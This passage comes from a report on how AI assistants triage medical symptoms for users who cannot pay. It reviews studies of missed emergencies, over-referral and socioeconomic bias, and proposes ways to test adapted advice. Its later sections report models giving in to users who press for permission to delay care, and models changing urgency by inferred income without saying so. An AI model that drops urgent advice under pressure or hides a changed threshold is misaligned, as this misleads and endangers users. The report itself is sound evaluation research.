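Some callers ignore the advice without realising it. In Denver, 94% said they had followed it, but what they reported doing matched the nurse's notes in only 70% of cases. They may have misunderstood or forgotten the advice, or the nurse may have recorded it badly. Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher also found that callers often reported different advice from what the nurse had recorded, and that callers' intentions and beliefs about health affected what they did. Insured Americans who ignore a nurse's advice seldom give money as the reason. More often, they think the patient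 is less ill than the nurse believed.

Tran and colleagues found that, among callers told to go to an emergency department, those who had already intended to go had about 2.6 times the odds of going compared with those who had planned to look after themselves. An assistant may therefore have the least influence on the people who most need to change their minds.

These rates may not apply to AI assistants, which cannot hear doubt in someone's voice and often cannot book an appointment. The Gallup survey, in which 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice, did not record what the assistant had told them, so it cannot show how many followed the advice. Researchers who only ask users whether they followed it should expect a gap like the one in Denver. A better study would compare the conversation with the user's later medical records and include what the user had planned to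 do before asking.

### What the findings mean for the four positions

The survey in which most patients saw little danger in missing their medicine supports the first position, because people who underestimate a risk need a plain account of it. But the RAND results weaken the argument that the woman can weigh the bill for herself, because people facing charges gave up valuable care as well as less valuable care. The Denver study also gives reason to watch for unequal advice, since nurses there recommended home care more often to callers outside managed care plans. The nurses could see each caller's insurance status but did not believe it had influenced them, and the study could not explain the difference.

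For the second position, the prices make it possible to replace the invented cost ratio with money. Chandra and colleagues cite $100,000 to $200,000 as the value that American researchers commonly put on a year of life. Suppose an insured person pays $150 for an unneeded emergency visit and an uninsured person pays $1,800. Using the lower value for a year of life and ignoring every other cost, the decision thresholds are:

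| Average loss from a missed emergency | Threshold if she pays $150 | Threshold if she pays $1,800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year of life ($100,000) | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| A tenth of a year ($10,000) | 1.5% | 15% |

For a possible heart attack or stroke, the bill changes the advice only when the risk is below about 2%, because a missed case can easily shorten someone's life by a year. The bill matters much more for problems that do limited harm when caught late. An $1,800 bill may harm someone with no savings by more than its dollar amount, which would raise her threshold, the level of risk at which seeking care is worth the bill. If she would also lose more from the illness than an insured person would, that lowers the threshold again.

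Poor follow-through is not in itself a reason to change the threshold. If g is the chance that she goes in when told to go, and s is the chance that she goes in when told to stay home, then:

expected benefit of saying "go" = (g − s) × [p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP]

A smaller gap between g and s makes the advice less useful, but the bracketed term still turns positive at the same probability. This assumes that people with and without an emergency respond to the advice the same way. If sicker people are more willing to go, telling people to go does more good for each unneeded visit, and the threshold should be lower.

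The long delays among insured patients who worried about cost give the third position some support, since help with the bill might have brought some of them in sooner. The follow-through figures are less favourable. The invented example for that position assumed that more people would go to a cheap clinic than to an emergency department, but nurse-line callers were less likely to follow advice to see a doctor or clinic than advice to go to an emergency department. Callers told to see a doctor or clinic mostly had less urgent problems, and many may have struggled to get an appointment. A cheap clinic that can see people the same day could therefore do better, though just naming a clinic is unlikely to be enough.

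The Denver study also offers evidence on the fourth position's question of what people would have done without advice. Only 16% of callers said they had planned to stay home, even though most were uninsured or had Medicaid. Of those 42 people, 14 went to hospital after the call. This gives some support to the view that advice is better than nothing, though the nurse asked about the original plan during the same call as giving the advice, which may have influenced the answers. Of the 148 callers who had planned to visit a clinic, 73 stayed home. The study did not check how good the nurses' advice was, so we can't tell whether staying home saved them a needless bill or delayed care they needed.

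## What assistants do now when a user says care is unaffordable

The Denver study could not show whether a caller's insurance had influenced the nurses. Researchers can check this more easily with an AI assistant by sending it the same case twice and mentioning a lack of insurance in only one version. The main test of this kind on a consumer product found no clear change in the urgency of the advice, but it was too small to rule out an effect. It also did not measure whether the assistant helped people find care they could afford.

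### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from January 9 to 11, 2026, just after its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes based on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and medical history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results.

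Each vignette then appeared in 16 versions, covering every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care. Messages with a barrier mentioned limited insurance, trouble with transport or the demands of work. Of the 960 answers, 480 were to these messages.

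The three physicians who set the correct answers settled on a single urgency level for half of the vignettes (the "clear" cases) and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest (the borderline cases). The vignette most like the case of the woman with the stomach ache, a sudden pain in the lower right abdomen, was borderline, and the physicians accepted either a visit within 24 to 48 hours or an immediate trip to the emergency department.

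Every message ended with the same instructions. The tool had to explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters for the urgency level, and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

### The effect of a stated barrier

Ramaswamy and colleagues counted under-referrals in clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department. In borderline cases, they counted how often the tool answered differently than it did for the plain version of the same case. The table compares answers with and without each detail. An odds ratio of 1 means the detail made no difference. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

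| Detail added | What they counted | Without it | With it | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access barrier | Under-referrals, clear cases | 19 of 112 | 16 of 112 | 0.51 (0.13 to 1.95) |
| Access barrier | Changed answers, borderline cases | 17 of 240 | 23 of 240 | 1.63 (0.73 to 3.64) |
| Friend's or relative's comment | Under-referrals, clear cases | 20 of 112 | 15 of 112 | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) |
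| Friend's or relative's comment | Changed answers, borderline cases | 8 of 240 | 32 of 240 | 11.69 (3.74 to 36.57) |

Neither result for the barrier is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. The odds of under-referral could have fallen to about an eighth or nearly doubled. The paper does not convert this range into percentage points, but it does so for race, where the counts are the same in reverse (16 of 112 for white patients and 19 of 112 for Black patients). Reversing the range for race suggests that a barrier could have lowered the under-referral rate by about 14 percentage points or raised it by about 8, which would mean about 80 more under-referrals for every 1,000 people with an urgent problem.

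The test is also smaller than it looks from the number of answers. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out in the published review that the added details hardly changed the tool's answers, so the 960 answers are not 960 separate tests. The 224 answers in the under-referral comparison come from only 14 vignettes, two versions of each of seven scenarios.

Of the 35 under-referrals in the table's first row, 28 came from a single asthma scenario. The tool got that scenario wrong in 28 of 32 answers, so a barrier could hardly have made the results worse. The ten vignettes that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours are more informative, because the tool could easily have told those patients to wait a few weeks. It did so in only 2 of 160 answers, so at most 2 of the 80 patients with a barrier got that advice. This is the best evidence that mentioning a barrier did not lead the tool to play down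 an urgent problem.

In borderline cases, the tool changed its answer six more times with a barrier than without one. The paper does not report the direction of those changes. Of all 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent and 19 became more urgent.

A comment from a friend or relative had a much larger effect on borderline cases. According to the paper's summary, these comments played down the symptoms, but according to its methods section, some raised a false alarm instead. Of the 32 answers that changed when there was a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The result still shows that the test could detect a large effect, so the barrier's effect on these cases was probably much smaller. People short of money may mention both at once, for example by writing that a sister thinks it is only gas and that they can't afford to go in. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the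 effect of each detail separately, so their results don't show whether the two together have a larger effect.

The results also have two gaps that matter for people who cannot pay. The barrier lines covered insurance, transport and work, and the paper reports them together, so the total could hide a reaction to insurance alone. None of the planned comparisons measured over-referral in clear cases, so they would not have detected a tool that saved uninsured people money by sending fewer of them to a doctor for a sore throat. The answers are public, so other researchers could check both.

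The comparisons also used only the letter, so an explanation that mentioned a health centre to an uninsured user scored the same as one that did not address the problem at all. The test is therefore evidence about whether the tool gives everyone the same urgency level, as it should under the first position, but not about whether it changes the route to care, as it should under the third.

### What the 52% and the 35% measure

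The test's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 answers (52%). All 64 answers came from two scenarios. After a reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more scenarios with textbook signs.

| Emergency | Answers that under-referred |
| --- | --- |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
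| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Across all six scenarios, the tool under-referred in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. OpenAI may have updated the tool between the original tests and the extra ones, which took place on January 27. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of real emergencies the tool would miss, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose.

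The difference matters for the fourth position's argument about whether an assistant is better than nothing. In that argument's invented example, an assistant that misses half of emergencies gets more people into care only if fewer than about a third of people with emergencies would have sought care without the assistant. If it misses 17%, that limit rises to about 70%.

The tool's explanations suggest why it did poorly on asthma. The patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. One answer noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. With diabetic ketoacidosis, the tool made mistakes only when it had test results, some of which it also called reassuring. It seems to recognise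 an emergency with classic signs but can miss one that is still developing. Early appendicitis is one of these, so the tool's perfect score on textbook emergencies offers only limited reassurance about the woman with the stomach ache.

For non-urgent cases, 35% of the tool's answers were correct, as Pulse reported. The published figure is easy to misread because the paper's summary gives it in brackets after a remark about dangerous failures. The other 65% of answers (83 of 128) recommended more care than needed. The tool never sent these patients to an emergency department, and most of the errors were one level too high, recommending a scheduled visit.

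The tool over-referred most often when it had no test results, which is the usual situation for someone at home. It over-referred in 61 of 64 answers based on symptoms alone and in 22 of 64 with test results. One patient, a 24-year-old, had had a sore throat and a slight fever for three days but could eat and drink. Without a test for strep, a bacterial throat infection, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers. With a negative test, it recommended staying home every time. At the approximate prices given earlier, the recommended visit would cost an uninsured person about $260.

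These results also rest on only four clearly non-urgent scenarios. In one, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and the tool advised seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 answers, as some doctors might.

### Whether the one-letter answer caused the errors

OpenAI told Pulse that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A reviewer had made a similar point before publication and suggested letting the tool answer freely and then sorting its answers into levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letter answers because they were easier to compare, and listed the restriction as a limitation.

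The first version of the paper by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera blamed the errors on the format rather than the models' capability. The revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), makes a narrower claim and reports two experiments. In the first, the researchers wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer freely. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

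The second experiment tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original vignettes, and its results were different. The researchers varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

| Message and answer | Answers within the accepted range | Under-referral in the four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original message, free text | 81% | 35% |
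| Rewritten in a patient's words, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, letter | 84% | 21% |

Here, the models scored worse when they answered in free text. Yet every free-text answer counted as an under-referral on the patient's-words version told the person to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner, and on the two symptoms-only cases the models typically said to go the same day. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, they told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) immediately, and to go to an emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, also graded the free-text answers. They went by the main recommendation, so they counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours".

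About 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten messages depended on something the patient still had to check or report, which a single urgency level cannot express. Such an answer could save someone an unneeded emergency visit, but only if they have a glucose meter or can afford one.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how graders scored it. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed with the original label for the asthma case and did not think emergency care was the only defensible answer. So the format explains some of the measured errors, and disagreement between doctors may explain others. The experiment used only the versions without a barrier, so it cannot show whether a remark about insurance has more effect on a free-text answer than on a letter choice.

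In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for where inside a model the format takes effect. They gave the same 60 cases to three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. The classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 while the models were reading the case, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Just before the models chose a letter, it scored 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53.

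The information about urgency was therefore present when the models read the case, but was harder to find when they answered. This loss may not have caused the errors. When the researchers altered related activity inside the smallest model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. Answering in free text raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by 17 percentage points but lowered the larger one's by 10. Changing only which letter stood for which advice raised the smaller model's accuracy from 55% to 70%.

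### How readily other models recommend emergency care

Yamin and colleagues used the same cases to test whether models miss emergencies because they fail to recognise the danger or because their threshold for referral is high. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to an emergency department now.

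Comparing the two sets of answers gives the cost ratio that best fits the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives four patients a 5%, 15%, 25% and 60% probability of an emergency, and advises only the last two to seek care. Its decision threshold is between 15% and 25%. If it is 20%, the threshold formula gives a cost ratio of 4, so the model acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unneeded visit. Yamin and colleagues estimated this ratio from 1,248 versions of the cases, for six models at three settings each.

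ChatGPT Health caught the emergency in 48% of its 64 answers about clear emergencies, and it sent about 10% of the non-emergencies to an emergency department. The other model families in the comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent in 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies. For every 1,000 people without an emergency, those models would send in about 20 to 180 more than ChatGPT Health did. Someone with good insurance might gladly accept those extra visits in return for fewer missed emergencies, but the choice would be harder for someone facing a bill of $1,400 or more.

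The comparison isn't entirely fair to ChatGPT Health, because the other models had to answer yes or no, while ChatGPT Health could also choose a visit within 24 to 48 hours, and it chose that in every emergency it missed. The 64 answers also come from the same two scenarios as the 52%, so the high catch rates may not hold for other emergencies.

Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to an unstated preference for avoiding unneeded referrals. The preference does not explain all of it, because GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, gave probabilities that would have caught more emergencies with the same number of false alarms. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the version in the original study was no longer available.

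They also told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unneeded visit, using seven ratios that ranged from 100 times as bad to a hundredth as bad. GPT-5.4 followed these instructions closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than instructed. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when they answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, and when told that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, with no increase in unneeded referrals.

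A developer who wanted the model to consider the user's bill could therefore write a different ratio into the instructions, and some models would apply it fairly accurately. It is less clear what happens when a user just says that she can't afford to go, though the model might react as if she had stated a different ratio.

The data that Yamin and colleagues released could help to answer this. They pooled the messages with and without a barrier in their analysis, but the files include each case's details and the model's probability and decision. For each model and setting, a researcher could match 624 messages that mention a barrier with the same messages without it. If the barrier lowered the probability, the model would be treating the illness as less likely to be an emergency. Supporters of the first position call this telling the user something false about her health. If the probability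 stayed the same but the model sent in fewer people, it would be applying a higher threshold without telling users. The researcher would need to separate the lines about insurance from those about transport and work.

### Audits that change income or insurance

Other researchers have directly changed the patient's finances in test cases, mostly hospital ones. In their audit, Aljohani and colleagues added lines about insurance or neighbourhood to 352 paediatric emergency cases. They report detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, before and after they trained it for triage. The table shows how often each line changed the model's rating.

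| Line added | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Trained model: less urgent | Trained model: more urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The original model lowered the urgency of uninsured children nearly three times as often as it raised it, but it lowered the urgency of insured children even more often. Perhaps almost any extra line about the family's circumstances makes a case look less urgent to this model. A fair test for bias against uninsured children therefore has to compare "uninsured" with "insured", and not only with a message that leaves insurance out.

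Larger models did not necessarily give steadier ratings. The lines about finances and living conditions changed the ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 57% of cases, lowering the urgency in 26% and raising it in 31%, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore such details. The model gave identical ratings when the researchers ran the same cases five times, so random variation does not explain the changes.

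These findings are a warning about what language models can do, but they are weak evidence of what consumer assistants do now. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and GPT-OSS from 2025, and newer models have replaced both. Also, the children in the cases had already reached a hospital.

The 2025 audit by Omar and colleagues is broader but also covers older models. It tested nine models on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessments. According to the summary by Aljohani and colleagues, the models' recommendations differed by income, housing, race and other details without a medical reason. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* studied three Chinese models and measured changes in diagnosis, which matter less here than the models' advice on where to go.

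### Over-referral in older and newer models

An assistant that treats everyone alike can still cost uninsured people more if it often recommends care they don't need. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on whether the patient in each case could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unneeded care more often than the physicians did.

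All five models are old by now: GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B. The researchers did not vary insurance or income. They rewrote some messages in a more emotional or hesitant tone, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewriting, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2.

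This could affect people who mention money, because someone afraid of a bill may also write fearfully. Adding a neutral line such as "I have no insurance" to a tidy case would not show how an assistant responds to that fear.

Newer models may be less likely to refer users for care they don't need. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems and collected 150 answers from each.

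| Model | Under-referral, all answers | Over-referral, all answers | Under-referral, high-risk questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 8 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 11 of 50 |

These over-referral rates of 5% to 7% are not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's much higher 65%, which covered only patients who could safely stay home. A third of the answers here were to high-risk questions, where advice can rarely, if ever, be too urgent, so the rate among people with minor problems, who would pay for a visit they did not need, could be higher.

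## How to test whether adapted advice is safe

When a developer changes an assistant to help people who cannot pay, for instance by having it name cheaper clinics and explain charity care, the developer needs to know whether the assistant now misses more emergencies and whether more people get care they can afford. Written cases can check for missed emergencies at low cost. Measuring whether more people get care requires a trial with real users, because it depends on what they do after reading the reply.

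### Scoring urgency and route separately

The developer can start by testing three versions of each case: one that does not mention money, one in which the user has good insurance, and one in which the user cannot pay. The insured version matters because a model may change its advice in response to any mention of insurance, not only to the lack of it.

A single label such as "emergency department" mixes up how soon someone needs care with where they should get it. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same case of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, symptoms that can mean dangerous pressure inside the skull, and changed only a sentence about the patient's circumstances. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" and 73% of uninsured patients to an emergency department, though it rated the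 danger at about 8 out of 10 for everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of privately insured patients and all uninsured patients there.

The models may have treated an uninsured person as unable to get a quick appointment elsewhere, though this reason did not appear in their explanations. A test that counted only emergency referrals would record the result as a rise in urgency. Wong used one set of symptoms and 30 replies per version, so the percentages are rough.

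Graders should therefore record the deadline in each reply, and separately whether the recommended place can do the examination by then. These invented replies to the woman with the stomach ache show the difference:

| Reply | Urgency | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Get examined by tomorrow morning. Try the health centre, and go to urgent care if it's full." | Unchanged | Adequate |
| "The health centre is cheaper. Go when it has an opening." | Lowered, because there is no deadline | Inadequate |
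| "Go to an emergency department now, since you have no doctor." | Raised | Adequate, but costs more than necessary |

Graders may be more lenient after reading about someone's debt, so one grader could score the reply's deadline for seeking care using a copy with the passages about money removed.

A developer who takes the second position, that cost should affect the threshold, can use the same test with a different pass mark. The advised urgency should then change only for people whose risk lies between the two published thresholds, and the reply should tell them it changed because of cost.

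Models also change their answers when the message stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which six models chose a different action in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical repeats. If an assistant changes its advice in 8% of pairs when the user mentions money, that could be a real effect or random variation, and running every version several times shows which it is.

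### Errors at every urgency level

For each of the four urgency levels, the developer should report how often the advice was not urgent enough, correct or too urgent, with separate figures for users who can and cannot pay. Clinicians should set the correct level before they see any replies. They should use the version of the case description that doesn't mention money, unless lack of money has changed the patient's health.

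Some messages are too vague for any level of care to be correct yet. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) included such cases and counted a request for the missing information as the right answer. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, 11 models gave responses with such a request only 33.5% of the time on average. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent visit straight away. An uninsured user might pay for that visit when one question would have shown that she could stay at home.

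### The largest rise in missed emergencies to accept

No test can prove that mentioning money causes no additional missed emergencies. The developer can instead decide in advance on the largest rise it would accept, known as a non-inferiority margin:

rise = share of emergencies missed when the user cannot pay − share missed when the message does not mention money

The assistant passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise lies below the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the measured rise is 0.5 points. The assistant passes if the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, but fails if it runs from −4 to 5, because that test was too small to rule out a rise of 5 points. It would be careless to report the second result as "no significant difference".

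Young and Matthews distinguish between showing that any difference is small and failing to detect one. In their tests of racial and sex bias, they could show that any difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. They also detected no difference in decisions about strong opioids, but their first study could not rule out one of about 20 percentage points. The ChatGPT Health test could not rule out a rise of about 8 percentage points in under-referral, so it would also fail a 2-point margin.

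The developer should also compare the new assistant with the old one on the messages that do not mention money. If the change made all of the assistant's advice worse, there could still be no gap between its advice on these messages and its advice on the ones that mention money.

A 1-point margin allows up to 10 more missed emergencies per 1,000. In theory, this could be offset if more people sought care when told to. If an assistant recognises 950 of 1,000 emergencies and half of those people go in, 475 get care. If it recognises 940 and help with the bill persuades 55% to go in, 517 get care. But nobody has measured such a gain, so a developer should not use it to justify a wide margin before a field trial. People who have gone without care because of cost should help choose the margin, along with clinicians.

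### How many emergencies the test needs

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If an assistant misses none of n independent emergencies, the highest miss rate that is still plausible is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

At that rate, an assistant would still get a perfect score one time in 20. For large tests, p is close to 3/n.

| Independent emergencies, none missed | True miss rate could still be |
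| --- | --- |
| 26 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row describes the test in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which used 300 questions that people had sent to an online medical service. Although Zhou and Li searched for emergency keywords to include more serious cases, the test contained only 26 emergencies. With so few, a model that caught all 26 might still miss one in nine emergencies outside the test.

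Comparing two versions of each case takes more emergencies. If mentioning money truly causes no extra misses, a test has about an 80% chance of showing this when:

number of emergencies ≈ 7.85 × (share of pairs in which only one version is missed) / margin²

If the two versions disagree in 4% of pairs, a test with a 2-point margin requires about 785 emergencies, and one with a 1-point margin requires about 3,140. Random variation in the model's answers increases disagreement, so taking the majority answer from several runs can reduce the number of emergencies required.

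These figures assume that the cases are independent, and rewording a case does not make a new one. Suppose a developer writes 20 emergencies in 16 versions each and the assistant gets all 320 right. The number of independent cases this is worth is roughly:

effective number = answers / (1 + (versions per case − 1) × r)

Here r measures how alike the results for one case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.9, the 320 answers provide about as much information as 22 independent cases. The true miss rate could then be as high as 13%, compared with about 1% for 320 separate emergencies.

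Large benchmarks have the same problem. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 conversations to test how models respond to pressure, but they cover only 60 topics, each worded ten ways. Hua and colleagues allow for related cases when they calculate their margins of error. They repeatedly draw new samples of whole cases, keeping all the stages of a case together, and measure how much the result varies. A developer with a limited budget should spend it on new emergencies, including early and atypical ones, before more wordings.

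### Better judgement or a moved threshold

An adapted assistant that sends fewer people to hospital may be better at telling emergencies from non-emergencies, or it may just require a higher risk before it refers anyone. The developer can tell which by running the old assistant at several thresholds and plotting the share of emergencies it catches against the share of non-emergencies it sends to hospital. In this invented example, the last two rows are competing new versions.

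| Assistant | Emergencies caught | Non-emergencies sent in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old, cautious setting | 98% | 40% |
| Old, usual setting | 95% | 25% |
| Old, relaxed setting | 90% | 15% |
| New version A | 90% | 15% |
| New version B | 95% | 15% |

Version A spares many people a medical bill, but the old assistant would have done the same at its relaxed setting. Version B is better at judging who needs medical care, perhaps because it asks more questions.

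Changing an assistant's instructions often reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table shows how results changed for four of the 11 models that Hua and colleagues tested when they added the short instruction about being safe and action-oriented. "Unneeded care" includes cases where the model should have asked a question first.

| Model | Needed care missed: before | After | Unneeded care advised: before | After |
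| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47.3% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6.8% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 59.3% |

Gemini Flash Lite was the only one of the 11 models to improve on both measures, and even it became worse at telling urgent patients to hurry. For the others, two points can't show whether judgement improved or only the threshold moved. To find out, a developer needs the whole curve, which they can draw by asking the model for a probability and varying the cut-off, or by stating different cost ratios, as Yamin and colleagues did.

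The developer should then check the chosen threshold on new cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds to decide whether a model needed more information. These were chosen to keep false alarms below 10% on one set of cases, but the rate was 15% to 16% on another set.

### Adapting to what the user says

An assistant should adapt its advice when a user says she cannot pay, but should not infer this from her address or writing style. Wong tested whether location affects the advice by replacing the sentence about insurance with a US postal code. Across six pairs of areas, Gemini 3.5 Flash advised 75% of patients from the poorer areas to go to an emergency department, compared with 64% from the richer areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice did not differ between richer and poorer areas, and GPT-5.4-mini's did not differ consistently.

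None of Gemini's 2,100 explanations mentioned income, cost or location, so reading them would not have revealed the pattern. An instruction to ignore where the patient lived only halved the gap. Wong's companion paper, *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), found that the language of the message could also shift a model's advice, because the model inferred a location from it.

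Using a person's address to find the nearest clinic is helpful, but the address should not change how urgently the assistant tells them to seek care. A test can enforce this by scoring the urgency of the advice separately from the route to care.

Dialect is harder to test because a rewritten message may differ in more than dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a model to turn "I have had tremors for a week" into "I been having tremors for a week", as a cue that the writer is Black. As its title suggests, an audit's conclusion can depend on which cue the researchers choose, so a test needs several. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models became less accurate when patients told the same case in their own voices, even though the messages did not state race or income. The developer should also include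 mixed cases, such as a user with an expensive address who says she has lost her job and cannot pay, and check that the assistant believes her.

### Users who press for permission to wait

Someone who fears a bill may not accept the first answer. *MedPRESS* simulates a user who states an unsafe belief and then argues for it over four more messages, citing past experience, friends and something they read, and finally demanding agreement. Averaged over 20 models, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of first replies to 75.7% of fifth replies. Models gave in soonest when the user was resisting advice to seek care. Many of the models were small or old, but even the best, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies. Instructing the models not to give in lowered the average rate of unsafe agreement from 58% to 44%.

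Health chatbots that people use can also drop correct emergency advice when a user plays down a symptom. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on WhatsApp in Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated users. One user, 18 weeks pregnant, reported bleeding. The Kenyan chatbot correctly called the bleeding urgent, but when she suggested that it was only from sex and had stopped, the chatbot told her that this was usually not a problem. It kept to its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios at first, and in all 9 after the developers changed its instructions and software.

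The software could close a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even if an urgent problem was still open. The developer therefore has to test the finished product as well as the model, because some failures had nothing to do with the model's medical judgement. Consistent advice can also be unsafe. After the changes, the South African chatbot refused seven times to say that a child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

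Mittal's team includes employees of the companies behind the test and the chatbots, and the same model played the users and graded the replies. An independent repeat would therefore be worthwhile. The team also warns against relying on user ratings, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

For the woman with the stomach ache, the test could add messages such as "my sister says it's gas", "I'll lose my shift" and "so Friday is fine?" None of these contains new medical information, so the assistant should advise care just as urgently as before. It can offer a cheaper way to get care and, once she has refused to go, a plan for what to do if warning signs appear. Some conversations should include new facts that matter, because otherwise an assistant that never changed its advice would pass. For example, if the man with the twisted ankle finds that he can walk after all and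 the bones are not tender, the assistant should drop its advice to get an X-ray.

### Why written cases are not enough

A written case usually contains every relevant fact, but a real user reveals facts a few at a time and may leave some out. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models either a complete hospital record or increasingly long parts of a conversation between a nurse and a patient. All six agreed less with the correct urgency level when they saw the conversation. Their ratings depended mostly on the first four turns, and later information hardly helped. If that is also true of consumer assistants, a user who mentions her debt before her symptoms may get different advice from one who mentions her symptoms first, so a paired test should try both orders.

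The strongest evidence that models perform differently when people use them comes from a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, with 1,298 participants in Britain. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases and chose the right level of care in 43%. Participants often left out details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with simulated users, whose results were better than those of the real participants and a poor predictor of them.

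That experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer assistants may ask better questions and narrow the gap, but a developer would have to test them with people to find out.

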